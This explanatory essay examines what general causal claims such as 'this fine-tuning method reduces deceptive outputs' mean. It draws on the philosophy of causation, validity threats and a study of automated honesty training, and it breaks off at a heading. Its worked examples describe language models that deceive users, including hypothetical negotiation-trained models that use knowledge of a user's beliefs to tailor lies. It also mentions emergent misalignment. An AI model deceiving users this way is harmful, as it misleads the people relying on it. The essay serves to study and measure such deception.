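# General causal claims about how training methods change the behaviour of AI models

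## What a general claim about a training method says

"This fine-tuning method reduces deceptive outputs" is a general causal claim, a statement that a kind of change to the training of AI models tends to produce a kind of change in their behaviour, though not necessarily in every case. Here, a deceptive output is an answer that gives the user a false belief even though other tests indicate that the model has the correct information. Researchers make general causal claims about many methods and behaviours, and developers use them to decide how to train their next model. Some models trained with such a method still deceive. Whether this refutes the claim depends on its meaning, and the sentence doesn't specify which models it covers, what they are compared with, or how often the effect occurs.

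The claim that a training method reduces deception has at least three readings. On the universal reading, every model that goes through the method deceives less than it would have otherwise. On the average reading, which is weaker, models that go through the method deceive less on average, but a few may be no better, or worse. On the single-case reading, one particular model, such as the assistant that a company released last month, deceives less because of the method.

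A model that still deceives occasionally doesn't refute any of these readings, because "less" is a comparison. If a model would have deceived in 20% of test conversations without the method and deceives in 12% with it, the method worked. To refute the universal reading, a critic needs a model whose rate of deception the method didn't lower. The average reading can still be true despite such a model, as long as improvements in other models outweigh it.

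Philosophers draw a similar distinction between single-case and general causal claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "the drought caused the famine" as an example of the first and "drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of the second. Neither kind of claim implies the other. A drowsy driver may crash because the brakes failed, and a model that went through honesty training may be honest because it was already honest before. The encyclopedia also distinguishes claims about amounts, such as that the dose of novocaine affects how much pain a dental patient feels. Many claims about training have this form, such as that the number of honest examples in the data affects how often the model deceives. The form alone does not specify whether more examples increase or decrease deception. Philosophers disagree about whether general claims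 are more than generalizations over single cases.

### The stages of training

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers set the weights by having the network predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example prompts and the answers they want. In preference optimization, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they picked. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

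Developers mix, repeat and reorder these stages. The stages also overlap, since one common way to do preference optimization is to train a grader on the comparisons and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. "Fine-tuning" can refer to any training after pretraining, so two papers on "fine-tuning for honesty" may describe quite different procedures.

A training intervention is a change, such as new data or a new scoring rule, that developers make somewhere in this sequence to alter the model's behaviour. The starting model is the one they apply it to, which may be a network fresh from pretraining or a finished assistant. The same intervention may affect the two differently. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use the term recipe for everything a developer controls. It covers the architecture, the data, the settings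 of the training algorithm and the seeds, which are the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A training run produces checkpoints, which are sets of weights that the developer saves at particular points, and anyone who tests "the model" is testing one of them.

### The treatment effect

To say what "less than it would have otherwise" means, König and colleagues borrow the potential outcomes framework from statistics. For any recipe there are two outcomes to think about: the one that would follow with the intervention, and the one that would follow without it. Their recipe-specific treatment effect is the difference between the two expected values:

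τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The symbol ψ stands for the recipe and a for the intervention, or treatment. The outcome y is whatever the researcher measures, here the percentage of test conversations in which the model deceives. y(a) is that percentage with the treatment, and y(∅) is the percentage under the unmodified recipe. E is an expected value, an average over the randomness the developer cannot control. In the example above, the effect is 12 minus 20, or −8 percentage points.

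A single checkpoint cannot show both outcomes, because its weights came from a run that either included the intervention or did not. More testing of a treated checkpoint gives a more exact estimate of y(a) but no information about y(∅). Testing the starting model gives y(∅) only if the unmodified recipe would have stopped there. If the model would have had further training anyway, the right comparison is a model that had that training without the intervention, because a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of the other training.

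Physicians face the same difficulty with patients, but developers can copy a starting model and train the copies in different ways, though the two runs may not be a truly matched pair. König and colleagues define a recipe as everything needed to repeat an individual run, including the seeds, and it determines the model except for some uncontrollable variation. A claim about their recipe-specific effect is therefore nearly a claim about a single case, because it concerns a particular architecture, dataset and set of seeds.

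The average reading needs a wider quantity, and they give a formula for that as well:

τ̄(a, y; Π) = E[τ(a, y; ψ)], with ψ drawn from Π

Π is a distribution over recipes, meaning a list of recipes with a weight for each. Suppose there are four equally common recipes, and the method changes their deception rates by −14, −12, −9 and +3 points. The average effect is −8, so the claim that the method reduces deception is true on the average reading but false on the universal reading, because deception rises under the fourth recipe. A developer who uses that recipe would do better without the method, but could not learn this from a more precise measurement of the average.

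The average also depends on which models are on the list. If nine models in ten came from the fourth recipe and the rest from the other three in equal parts, the same method would raise deception by about 1.5 points on average, even though its effect on each recipe would be unchanged. A claim that a method works "on average" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which recipes are included and how each is weighted. Papers on training methods can easily leave this out, because the list defaults to the models at hand.

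### Four kinds of validity

The ideal experiment would be to train many models with the intervention and many without, at the scale of interest, and compare the averages. Nobody can afford this for the largest models, so researchers use smaller models, fewer runs or models that others have already released. König and colleagues sort the possible problems into four categories from the social sciences. Their cases concern benchmark scores, privacy and similar topics, but the categories also apply well to deception.

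Statistical validity is about whether an estimate from a limited, noisy sample is reliable. Suppose a team trains one model with the method and one without, asks each 100 questions, and counts 12 deceptive answers from the first and 20 from the second. A gap that size can easily arise by chance from the choice of questions. Asking 10,000 questions would remove that problem, but the team would still have only two models, and models trained with the same method can differ just because of their random seeds.

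Even a reliable difference may have another cause, which is a problem of internal validity. Suppose a company's recent assistants deceive less than its old ones, and only the recent ones had the honesty training. They also had newer data, and perhaps a different architecture. König and colleagues give calendar time as a typical confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together without one producing the other. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with less computation, but better architecture may not be the reason, because over the same years developers have also tuned the training data towards what the benchmarks test. Selection can also bias a comparison. If a developer trains ten models with the method and publishes only the one that deceives least, comparing that model with ordinary ones overstates the method's effect. A well-designed controlled experiment avoids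 these problems because the researchers decide which runs get the treatment.

External validity is whether a real effect carries over to the training recipe that matters. A small model may lie clumsily, contradicting itself within a few sentences, and a method that removes clumsy lies could leave a larger model's consistent ones in place. König and colleagues point out that no number of experiments on small models can settle this without a check at the larger scale.

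The last heading, construct validity, is about whether the treatment and the measurement match the words in the claim. If researchers measure deception by counting false answers to factual questions, a method that only teaches the model more facts will lower the count. The model's answers will be more accurate, but it will be wrong to say that the method "reduces deceptive outputs". The treatment can also fail to match the claim. König and colleagues give the example of privacy studies that fine-tune a model repeatedly on some data because this uses less compute than including the data once in pretraining. Models memorize more under repetition, so these studies tend to overestimate how much private information leaks. A study that fine-tuned a model on deceptive text to learn what such text does in pretraining would risk the same error. König and colleagues' formal account limits construct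 validity to substitutions of this sort and sets aside whether the original measure captured the concept. That question is hard to set aside for deception, because whether an answer is deceptive depends on what information the model has.

### How readers take general sentences

Linguists call a sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" a generic. It describes a category without a word such as "all", "most" or "some" to specify how much of the category it covers. Generics can be true despite exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains that one boy who never touches a toy truck makes "All boys play with trucks" false but leaves "Boys play with trucks" true, arguably because "boys" in the second sentence refers to the category as a whole rather than to its individual members. Similarly, people accept that lions have manes, though lionesses have none. *Generic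 Causation* extends the point to causal claims, noting that "smoking causes cancer" does not mean that all smoking causes cancer. So in ordinary usage, "this method reduces deception" can be true even if the method failed in one model.

It is unclear how many exceptions a general claim can have and still be true. In the experiments in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, people's acceptance of a generic depended on how common the feature was in the group, how common it was in other groups, and how much it mattered. The researchers had also expected people to accept generics about rare but harmful features, as examples in the theoretical literature suggest, but their participants mostly did not. So there is no agreed percentage of models at which the sentence about deception becomes true.

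People also infer more from a generic than they require before accepting it. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes four experiments by Cimpian and colleagues (2010) with imaginary animals. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" when fewer than half of lorches had them. When told only that lorches have purple feathers, they assumed that over 90% did. If readers of AI research behaved the same way, an author could write that a method "reduces deception" when it did so in a minority of models, and readers would expect it to do so in nearly all.

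DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined 1,149 articles in psychology journals and found at least one generic about the results in 89% of them. DeJesus (2020), in *How scientists communicate*, reports that studies with larger samples did not use more generics, so generic wording is no sign that a study had a broader basis. In experiments with 1,578 readers, the team found that people judged findings more important when they were stated as generics than when the wording was more specific.

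Later work suggests that the effect on readers is smaller and less regular. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults real health headlines in the form "X helps Y", in the past tense ("X helped Y") or with "some" ("X helps some Y"), and asked what share of Y would benefit. The average answers were 54.2%, 55.0% and 50.0%. Readers do not seem to have taken the generic as close to universal, the past tense made no detectable difference, and "some" lowered the estimate by only four points. These headlines were about real treatments rather than imaginary birds, so readers presumably drew on what they already believed about medicine.

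In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how broadly 18 conclusions from psychology and biomedicine applied, on a five-point scale from only the people in the study to everyone. Across all groups, which included two chatbots, past-tense versions scored about a third of a point lower than generics. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. The researchers did not measure how familiar each finding was, so they can't fully separate how people read the words from what they knew about the subject. But if the pattern holds for AI research, a specialist who writes "reduces deception" and means "reduces deception in the models we tried"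 can't count on an official or a journalist to read it that way.

Summaries can also drop an author's qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models, the newest from early 2025, with the scientific texts they summarized. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The models varied widely, and the summaries of abstracts by the three Claude models tested were not significantly broader than the originals. Overall, asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely than simply asking for a summary did.

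Clelland and Haigh advise writers to state the limits of a finding outright, because a change of tense is too subtle to signal them. A claim about a training method might then read, "In twenty pairs of runs from one starting model, the method lowered the share of deceptive answers from 20% to 12% on average, and raised it in two pairs." This is clumsier than "this method reduces deceptive outputs", but readers can tell what would count as a counterexample.

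## How a claim can be true when some trained models fail

Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about how many exceptions a general causal claim can have and still be true. Most of them were thinking of smoking, aspirin or poison, but their accounts apply just as well to training methods, and the same results can make a claim true on one account and false on another.

An invented case shows the differences. Suppose every starting model deceives in 20% of test conversations if nobody changes its training. A certain method cuts the rate to 8% in 80% of starting models and raises it to 26% in the other 20%. The average with the method is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 26 = 11.6%, so the average treatment effect is −8.4 percentage points. Suppose also that the models that got worse had all been trained earlier to win negotiations. The method gives a model better information about what the user believes.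 Most models use this information to correct the user's mistakes better, but the models trained to negotiate use it to tailor their lies to the user. In practice too, whether a method helps or harms may depend on the starting model.

### Raising the probability in every context

In a probabilistic theory of causation, a cause makes its effect more likely. On such a theory, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to get it than non-smokers, even though many smokers never do. For the invented method, the effect is an honest answer, where "honest" just means "not deceptive". The method raises the probability of an honest answer from 80% to 92% in most models and lowers it from 80% to 74% in the negotiators.

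Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, begins with a difficulty for simple comparisons of this kind. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, but smokers happen to exercise a great deal, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. Smokers could then have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though smoking makes matters worse both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Cartwright's remedy is to compare like with like. C causes E, she proposes, if and only if

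P(E | C & K) > P(E | K) for every K,

where K is a full description of the other causes of E, each either present or absent. One K might be "exercises, no family history of heart disease", and another "doesn't exercise, has a family history".

Only causes of E belong in K. Cartwright illustrates this with the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it admitted a smaller proportion of them than of men. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found that most departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, and that women tended to apply to departments with high rejection rates. Dividing the applicants by department is a reasonable defence because applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejection. Roller-skating skill doesn't, so dividing them by that would be no defence even if the gap disappeared. Similarly, a critic can't refute a claim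 about a training method by sorting models by the first letter of their names until the method seems to fail in some group. K should also exclude the steps by which the cause works. If a method works by improving a model's information about the user's beliefs, comparing only models with equally good information would hide its effect.

The invented method fails Cartwright's test because it makes honesty less likely in one context, previous negotiation training. Individual failures alone wouldn't make it fail the test, since Cartwright holds that "aspirin relieves headaches" is true even though some particular aspirins don't relieve them. But models with negotiation training are like a type of patient in whom aspirin makes a headache more likely.

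Cartwright's approach can save part of the claim by narrowing it. Swallowing an acid or an alkali poison may kill, but swallowing both may do no harm. She describes this by saying that either poison without the other causes death, while the two together do not. Similarly, the method reduces deception in models without negotiation training and increases it in models with that training. She denies that this lets anything count as a cause, because some further factor must be present just when the effect reverses, and that factor must pass the same test. Nobody could split the claim this way if nothing distinguished the 20% from the rest.

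The paper also has a more lenient test for decisions. A woman deciding whether to smoke may not know whether she will take up exercise. In such cases Cartwright weights the result for each possible background by the probability of that background. Similarly, a developer who adapts a model bought from another company may have no record of its earlier training. If her model is equally likely to be any of the starting models, she can expect 88.4% honest answers with the method and 80% without. The method is an effective strategy for her, although the general causal claim is false.

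*A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1993) describes Ellery Eells's theory as the most developed of this family. Eells classifies a factor as positive for an effect if it raises the effect's probability in every context, negative if it lowers it in every context, neutral if it never changes it, and mixed otherwise. The classification depends on the population. The invented method is mixed for honesty among all starting models, positive among those without negotiation training, and negative among those with it. Brian Skyrms suggested a looser rule, under which a cause must raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. Under that rule, a method that made other models more honest and had no effect on those with negotiation training would count as a cause of honesty, but a method that made those models less honest would not.

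Eells defended his four labels partly by arguing that they convey more about the underlying probabilities. A developer can learn from "mixed", but not from "reduces deception", that there are exceptions to look for. However, "mixed" applies both to a method that helps 99 models in 100 and to a method that helps 1 in 100, so it is of little use without the numbers.

### Averaging over a population

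John Dupré thought the requirement of agreement in every context was a mistake. His counterexample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* tells it, is a very rare gene that makes smoking lower its carriers' risk of lung cancer. If doctors discovered such a gene, people would presumably go on saying that smoking causes lung cancer. On the every-context test they would be wrong. Dupré's alternative is that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in a fair sample, one that represents the population accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses this as a comparison of two weighted averages:

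Σ P(E | C & B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C & B) × P(B)

The sums run over the background contexts B, and P(B) is the share of the population in context B. For the invented method, the left side is 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.884 and the right side is 0.80, so the method passes, meaning that it reduces deception in the population of starting models as a whole.

In *Probabilistic Causality*, his rejoinder to Eells, Dupré (1990) notes that nobody can rule out a small minority whom smoking protects. If one such group would make the claim that smoking causes cancer false, then nobody has good reason to believe it, which would vindicate the tobacco industry's apologists. Looking harder would not help much, because n relevant yes-or-no factors make 2ⁿ combinations. Dupré finds 31 factors plausible for heart attacks, which gives about two billion combinations, with roughly one person in each on average.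 Similarly, thirty relevant yes-or-no choices about data, settings and earlier training give over a billion training recipes, and no laboratory could sample more than a tiny part of them.

He also objects that if only uniform effects count as causal, as the every-context test implies, even the best experiments provide almost no causal knowledge about the population. An experiment that randomly assigns people or models to treatment measures an average effect. It doesn't show whether that average comes from uniform benefits or from a mix of large benefits and some harm.

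Eells replied that Dupré had forgotten to say which population a claim is about. For example, we can say that smoking prevents cancer in people with the odd constitution and causes it in everyone else. Dupré accepts that every claim needs a population, but he wants one that researchers can identify in advance. Researchers using Eells's approach wouldn't know which population their claim covered until they had found every factor that matters.

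Eells's other objection is harder to answer. If smoking protected people who exercise and harmed people who don't, Dupré's verdict on smoking would depend on how many people exercise. Like any average, the verdict on the invented method depends on the mix of models, and it would flip if negotiators made up more than two-thirds of them. Dupré sees nothing wrong with this. Smoking might have been good for human hearts if our biochemistry were different, and he doesn't see why people's habits should matter less than their biochemistry. That is a fair answer about smoking, but it is less satisfactory for AI, because developers can change how they train most models within a year or two. An average claim about training methods may therefore go out of date much faster than one about human bodies.

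The two sides could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about what "causes" means. Dupré's account better fits what experimenters can learn, since they can estimate an average and can't inspect every context. But no model in the example changes by the average of −8.4 points, because each one either improves by 12 points or gets worse by 6. Dupré grants that knowing of a group in which an effect reverses may be very valuable. He thinks this knowledge adds to the claim about the whole population without refuting it.

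Dupré suspects his opponents of "covert determinism", the assumption that a cause's effect would always go in one direction if enough background factors were fixed. He thinks some causes may have opposite effects even in a fully uniform population. If training is like that, searching the histories of the failed models will not explain all the failures, and an average effect may be the most anyone can state.

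Some philosophers think general claims describe a special kind of causation. Eells, for example, had one theory for general claims and another for single cases. Hausman (2010), in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, argues instead that general claims are generalizations about particular cases. According to *Generic Causation*, many philosophers of science have inferred that there must be causation between properties, or at different levels, because causal generics tolerate exceptions. But ordinary generics such as "dogs have tails" tolerate them too. If causal generics work the same way, the 80/20 claim can be true just as "dogs have tails" is, and the only causation involved takes place in particular training runs. On either view, as Sober observes, smoking can be a positive factor for heart attacks in Harry's population without having caused Harry's heart attack, and it can have caused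 his without being a positive factor in the population.

### The choice of alternative

All of these tests compare a cause with its absence, and absence can mean more than one thing. Hitchcock gives the example of a drug trial in which 20% of patients recover on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose and 90% on a strong dose. Patients who didn't get the moderate dose had either the placebo or the strong dose. If those two groups are the same size, 55% of these patients recover, so the moderate dose seems to prevent recovery. If there are more than five placebo patients for every two on the strong dose, fewer than 40% of them recover, so the moderate dose seems to promote recovery. Hitchcock finds this absurd, since the effect of a moderate dose should depend on the chemistry of the drug and the body, not on how many other people got a placebo.

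His solution is to treat a causal claim as information about a function that gives the probability of the effect for each value of the cause. The moderate dose is better than the placebo and worse than the strong dose, and there is no further question of whether it simply "causes recovery". On this view, "the method reduces deception" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. Compared with no change in training, the invented method lowers the average rate from 20% to 11.6%. If a rival method brings every starting model to 10%, the rival is better on average and is the one to use for negotiators, although the first method is better in the 80% of models where it brings the rate to 8%.

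The dose also matters. In a variation on the example, 20% of patients survive without complications on placebo, 30% on the moderate dose and 10% on the strong one. Whether "taking the drug" helps then depends on how many patients take each dose. "Honesty training" can be ambiguous in the same way, because it may refer to training on a thousand examples or on a million. Specifying the alternative and the dose still doesn't settle whether to average over the negotiators. Hitchcock mostly sets that problem aside by assuming a population with a uniform background.

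### Sufficient sets, interventions and powers

Hume's account of causation doesn't use probabilities. It defines a cause as an event of a kind that is always followed by the effect, so every failed model would refute the claim. John Stuart Mill noticed that a single factor is rarely enough to produce an effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains, he took the cause to be the whole set of conditions sufficient for the effect, including the absence of anything that would prevent it. For J. L. Mackie, who also counted individual conditions as causes, a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect (an INUS condition). A short circuit can cause a house fire even though the fire also needs oxygen and something flammable nearby, and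 even though other fires start without a short circuit.

In the invented case, one set of conditions sufficient for a fall in deception contains the method, the absence of negotiation training, and whatever else the method needs. The method is a necessary part of that set, so it causes less deception wherever the set is complete. The method and negotiation training also belong to a set that is sufficient for a rise in deception. Mackie's account therefore implies both "the method causes less deception" and "the method causes more deception", each true of some models. The account explains well how a method that works can still fail when another part of the set is missing. It does not show how often this happens, and as it stands it applies only where the full set guarantees the effect.

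James Woodward's account of causation concerns what would happen if somebody changed the cause. According to Henschen's *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality*, Woodward's central definition is that X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while the other variables stay fixed at some value. An intervention must change X without affecting Y by any other route. For example, adding honest examples to a training run would not count as an intervention on the content of the data if it also made the run twice as long, because the extra length might affect deception by itself.

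The words "at some value" make this a much weaker requirement than Cartwright's. Changing the method changes the rate of deception in ordinary models, so the method is a cause. The rise in deception among the negotiators would also have been enough, since the definition only requires a change, in either direction. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, notes that an arrow between two variables in a modern causal graph also doesn't show whether the first raises or lowers the second. Researchers work out the direction afterwards from the data and their causal assumptions. He suggests that the older theorists insisted on probability raising because they lacked an adequate theory of confounding.

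Woodward also considers how widely a relationship holds, which he calls its invariance. Kowalenko, in *Manipulationism, Ceteris Paribus Laws, and the Bugbear of Background Knowledge*, describes invariance as a matter of degree. Fundamental laws of physics hold under nearly all conditions, whereas a statistical link between newspaper endorsements and votes may hold only in one place for a short time. In the invented case, "the method lowers deception by 12 points" holds across all starting models without negotiation training, but not across others. Knowing this range is more useful to a developer than knowing only that the method is a cause, because she can check whether her own model falls within it.

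A further tradition explains general claims by causal powers. If all ten of a man's children happen to be girls, "his children are girls" still sounds wrong as a general statement, because nothing about being his child makes one a girl. "Aspirin relieves headaches" sounds right because there is something about aspirin that relieves them. One way to measure a power is to ask how much of the available room for improvement the cause takes up:

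(P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)) / (1 − P(E | not-C))

In ordinary models the invented method raises honesty from 80% to 92%, which is 12 points out of a possible 20, or a power of 0.6. Over all the models the gain is 8.4 points out of 20, or 0.42. These fractions can be read as powers only if the method acts independently of the other causes of honesty, which is not true for the negotiators. Someone who believes in powers can say that the method has the power to reduce deception and that negotiation training redirects it, but this only restates the observed frequencies unless they also explain how the method works.

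### "Other things being equal"

A researcher might try to deal with the negotiators by saying that the method reduces deception other things being equal, or *ceteris paribus*, as philosophers often put it. The usual complaint is that such a clause makes a claim trivial and unfalsifiable, because its defenders can answer each failure by saying that other things were not equal.

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, thinks the clause has a legitimate use. He starts with the ways a causal mechanism can fail. A condition it needs may be missing, something may interfere with it, or another process may undo its result. For instance, printing money tends to cause inflation, but not if people stuff the new notes into their mattresses. Nobody could list all the exceptions. One response is to read the clause as weakening "all" to "most", which would make the hedged claim about the invented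 method true, since the method works in 80% of models. Another is to read it as only a warning that the statement is incomplete.

Strevens instead reads the hedge as a restriction on scope. A hedged claim that F brings about G means, roughly, that F brings about G through a particular mechanism whenever the conditions for that mechanism to work are met. Researchers can make such a claim without knowing those conditions, as long as they pick out the mechanism, which they can do by pointing to examples. Henrietta Leavitt, for example, found a relation between the brightness and the period of certain variable stars long before anyone understood why they varied. On Strevens's reading, her hypothesis was about whatever mechanism was at work in the stars she had studied. When astronomers later found similar-looking stars that didn't fit the relation and turned out to vary for another reason, they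 treated them as a new kind of star and kept the hypothesis.

The clause therefore protects a claim from only some failures. Strevens imagines grey ravens that seem to refute "ravens are black" until biologists discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the normal development of their plumage. The grey birds were never counterexamples, because the claim was about ravens' natural colouring. If the ravens had been naturally grey, the claim would have been false even with the clause. His example of a claim that turned out false is the Phillips curve, the idea that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. A mechanism does produce this pattern as long as people's expectations of inflation stay constant. But economists meant the claim to describe the actual post-war economies, where expectations changed, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

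Whether the claim about the invented method is true depends on which mechanism the researchers had in mind. If they meant the one at work in most of their models, where better information leads to better corrections, the hedged claim is true. It doesn't cover the negotiators, because negotiation training removes a condition that the mechanism needs. If they meant whatever the method does in the models that companies release, and many of those can negotiate, the claim is false for the same reason as the Phillips curve. There may also be no single mechanism. Strevens discusses a claim about diabetes made before doctors knew that its two main types work differently, which could still be useful. He also discusses a claim about "hysteria", a Victorian diagnosis that covered unrelated complaints, and considers that claim defective rather than false. "Deception" might turn out to be like either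 of these.

Strevens shows that a hedged claim can be false, but not that researchers can always tell when it is. The biologists in his example needed decades to find the pollutant. A team whose method fails in some model can always suggest that an unknown factor interfered, but the suggestion deserves credit only once they name the factor and show that the method works when they remove it. A hedged claim can also be true of a mechanism that rarely succeeds. Strevens points out that "sperm fertilize eggs" is true although hardly any sperm do. A developer who reads that a method reduces deception, other things being equal, still doesn't know how often that condition holds.

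Woodward thinks causal claims don't need the clause "other things being equal". One of his examples is the claim that a certain drug treatment causes recovery from a certain type of tumour. On Henschen's account, Woodward thinks the problem arises only when philosophers rewrite this as "all patients who have the treatment recover", which is false, and then add the clause to repair it. The repair is too permissive if it only requires that some further condition would guarantee the result, because "all human beings speak French" would then count as a hedged law, since anyone would speak French under some conditions. The original claim does not require every patient to recover, and doctors can test it by assigning patients to treatment at random and comparing recovery rates. Researchers can test "the method reduces deception" in the same way, by randomly assigning starting models to be trained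 with or without the method.

On Woodward's position, a failure in a single model doesn't threaten a general causal claim, so there is no need to explain each failure away. But he counts the tumour claim as true if recovery depends on the treatment in some patients, and a claim about "some" is also hard to refute. A trial that finds no effect in one group of models doesn't rule out an effect in another.

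Henschen replies that Woodward's own definition implicitly contains the clause. Anyone applying a causal claim has to assume that known factors stay constant, minor ones stay negligible, and no unknown factor interferes. In a comparison of two training runs, the known factors might be the learning settings, the minor ones rounding differences between processors, and the unknown one an unnoticed software fault. Henschen concludes that, strictly speaking, no experiment can test a causal claim conclusively, because nobody can be certain that no unknown factor interferes. Random assignment is a good practical remedy, and he doesn't recommend giving it up.

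Kowalenko objects that Woodward has to rely on background knowledge to decide which circumstances count. Woodward considers only "serious possibilities", which he judges by how probable they are, by custom and moral expectations, by what current technology can control, and by the investigator's purposes. He admits that there is probably no algorithm for this. Kowalenko adds that the judgement also depends on which theory one accepts. For example, a follower of Max Weber and a classical Marxist would disagree about how likely it is that a group's religious beliefs affect its wealth. Kowalenko argues that hedged generalizations, which leave room for such background knowledge, suit the social sciences better than Woodward's invariant ones. The same problem arises with the negotiators. One researcher may dismiss them as laboratory curiosities, while another expects every commercial assistant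 to bargain for its users before long, and the two will disagree about whether the method "works" even if they accept the same data.

### "It works somewhere" and "it will work here"

In her later work on public policy, Cartwright distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse when they say that something works. "It works somewhere" means that a measure produced its effect in at least one setting, which a good experiment can establish. "It will work here" is a prediction about a new setting, and repeating the original experiment in the original place would do little to support it. Supporting it takes evidence that the measure can play the same causal role in the new setting and that the supporting factors are present there. Supporting factors are whatever else a cause needs to produce its effect, which are the remaining members of Mackie's sufficient set. For example, a struck match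 lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen around it.

Construct validity matters for such predictions too. Cartwright and Stegenga note that people may want an educational programme that prepares children for full and independent lives, but a study needs a precise outcome, such as scores on a particular reading test.

For the developer with the second-hand model, the absence of negotiation training is a supporting factor. If she knows nothing about the model's past, she can expect an improvement of 8.4 points, with a one in five chance of making the model worse. If she learns that the model never had negotiation training, she can expect the full 12 points. If it did have such training, she could use another method or look for a way to undo the training first, although the result would be a new combination that the original experiment did not include.

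## Controlled experiments on a single starting model

To show that a training method works in at least one case, researchers can run a controlled experiment. They make two copies of one starting model, apply the training intervention to one (the treated model), and either leave the other (the control) alone or train it in some other way. They then ask both models the same questions, have the same grader score the answers for deception, and subtract one model's rate of deception from the other's. Because the copies started out identical, the starting model's history can't explain a difference between them.

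### The choice of control

Suppose a starting model deceives in 20% of test conversations, and honesty training brings this down to 12%. Another copy, fine-tuned for just as long on harmless data such as recipes and travel questions, deceives in 17%. A copy trained with a rival honesty method deceives in 11%. The effect of the honesty training is then −8 percentage points if the control is the starting model, −5 if it is the copy trained on harmless data, and +1 if it is the copy trained with the rival method.

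The first figure compares the trained model with the untrained starting model, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who would otherwise do nothing. Part of that difference may have little to do with honesty, since any further training can change how long a model's answers are or how closely it follows a prompt. The copy trained on harmless data had the same amount of training without the honest examples, so the −5 points are a better estimate of the effect of those examples' content. Researchers who study emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training data leads to broad bad behaviour, use secure code as a control for insecure code in the same way. The comparison with the rival is relevant to a developer who has already decided to do some honesty training and wants to know which kind. The rival is the better choice for her, even though the first method does reduce deception.

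### An automated search for honesty training

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports hundreds of small experiments of this kind, most of them with the untrained model as the control. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, write up a method, train a copy of the starting model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and receive a score from a separate program. The agents could see one another's scores and code, but were not allowed to train on test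 questions or on answers from a stronger model.

For deception, the starting model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion weights. The agents tried to raise its scores on three parts of a benchmark called MASK, which counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when it isn't under pressure. Teaching the model more facts therefore won't by itself improve its score. But these tests cover only lying under pressure, which Chen and colleagues treat as a different mechanism from lying on instruction.

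Chen and colleagues started from Gemma because, for each behaviour, they picked the usable model with the most room for improvement. They excluded any model that already scored above 0.9 out of 1 on one of the tests. This makes sense for developing a method, since the agents can't improve much on a model that hardly ever lies. But it also means that the result comes from a model with a serious problem, so a developer whose model has a mild one can't assume the same effect.

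### How the score works

On each benchmark *b*, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which Chen and colleagues call the closed fraction:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is 1. If Gemma answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, training closes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 of the gap between the baseline and the optimum. This fraction has the same form as the measure of causal power in the previous section. It also equals the proportional reduction in failures, since dishonest answers fell by half, from 40% to 20%.

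Chen and colleagues wanted to reward methods that improve every benchmark, so they combine the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* fractions together and takes the *n*th root. A method with closed fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 has an arithmetic mean of 0.34, but its geometric mean is only about 0.17 (the cube root of 0.005). A second method that closes 0.25 on all three benchmarks has a mean of 0.25 on either calculation, so it ranks above the first only when the geometric mean is used. If a method leaves even one benchmark at or below its baseline, its overall score is zero.

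By this measure, the winning deception method closed 82% of the gap. This figure combines three tests of one trained model, so it isn't an average treatment effect. The amount of lying that remains depends on the baseline. An 82% cut leaves 9% dishonest answers if the model began at 50%, and under 2% if it began at 10%. Results on the three tests could also differ widely, because closed fractions of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.61 would also have a geometric mean of 0.82.

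### The winning method

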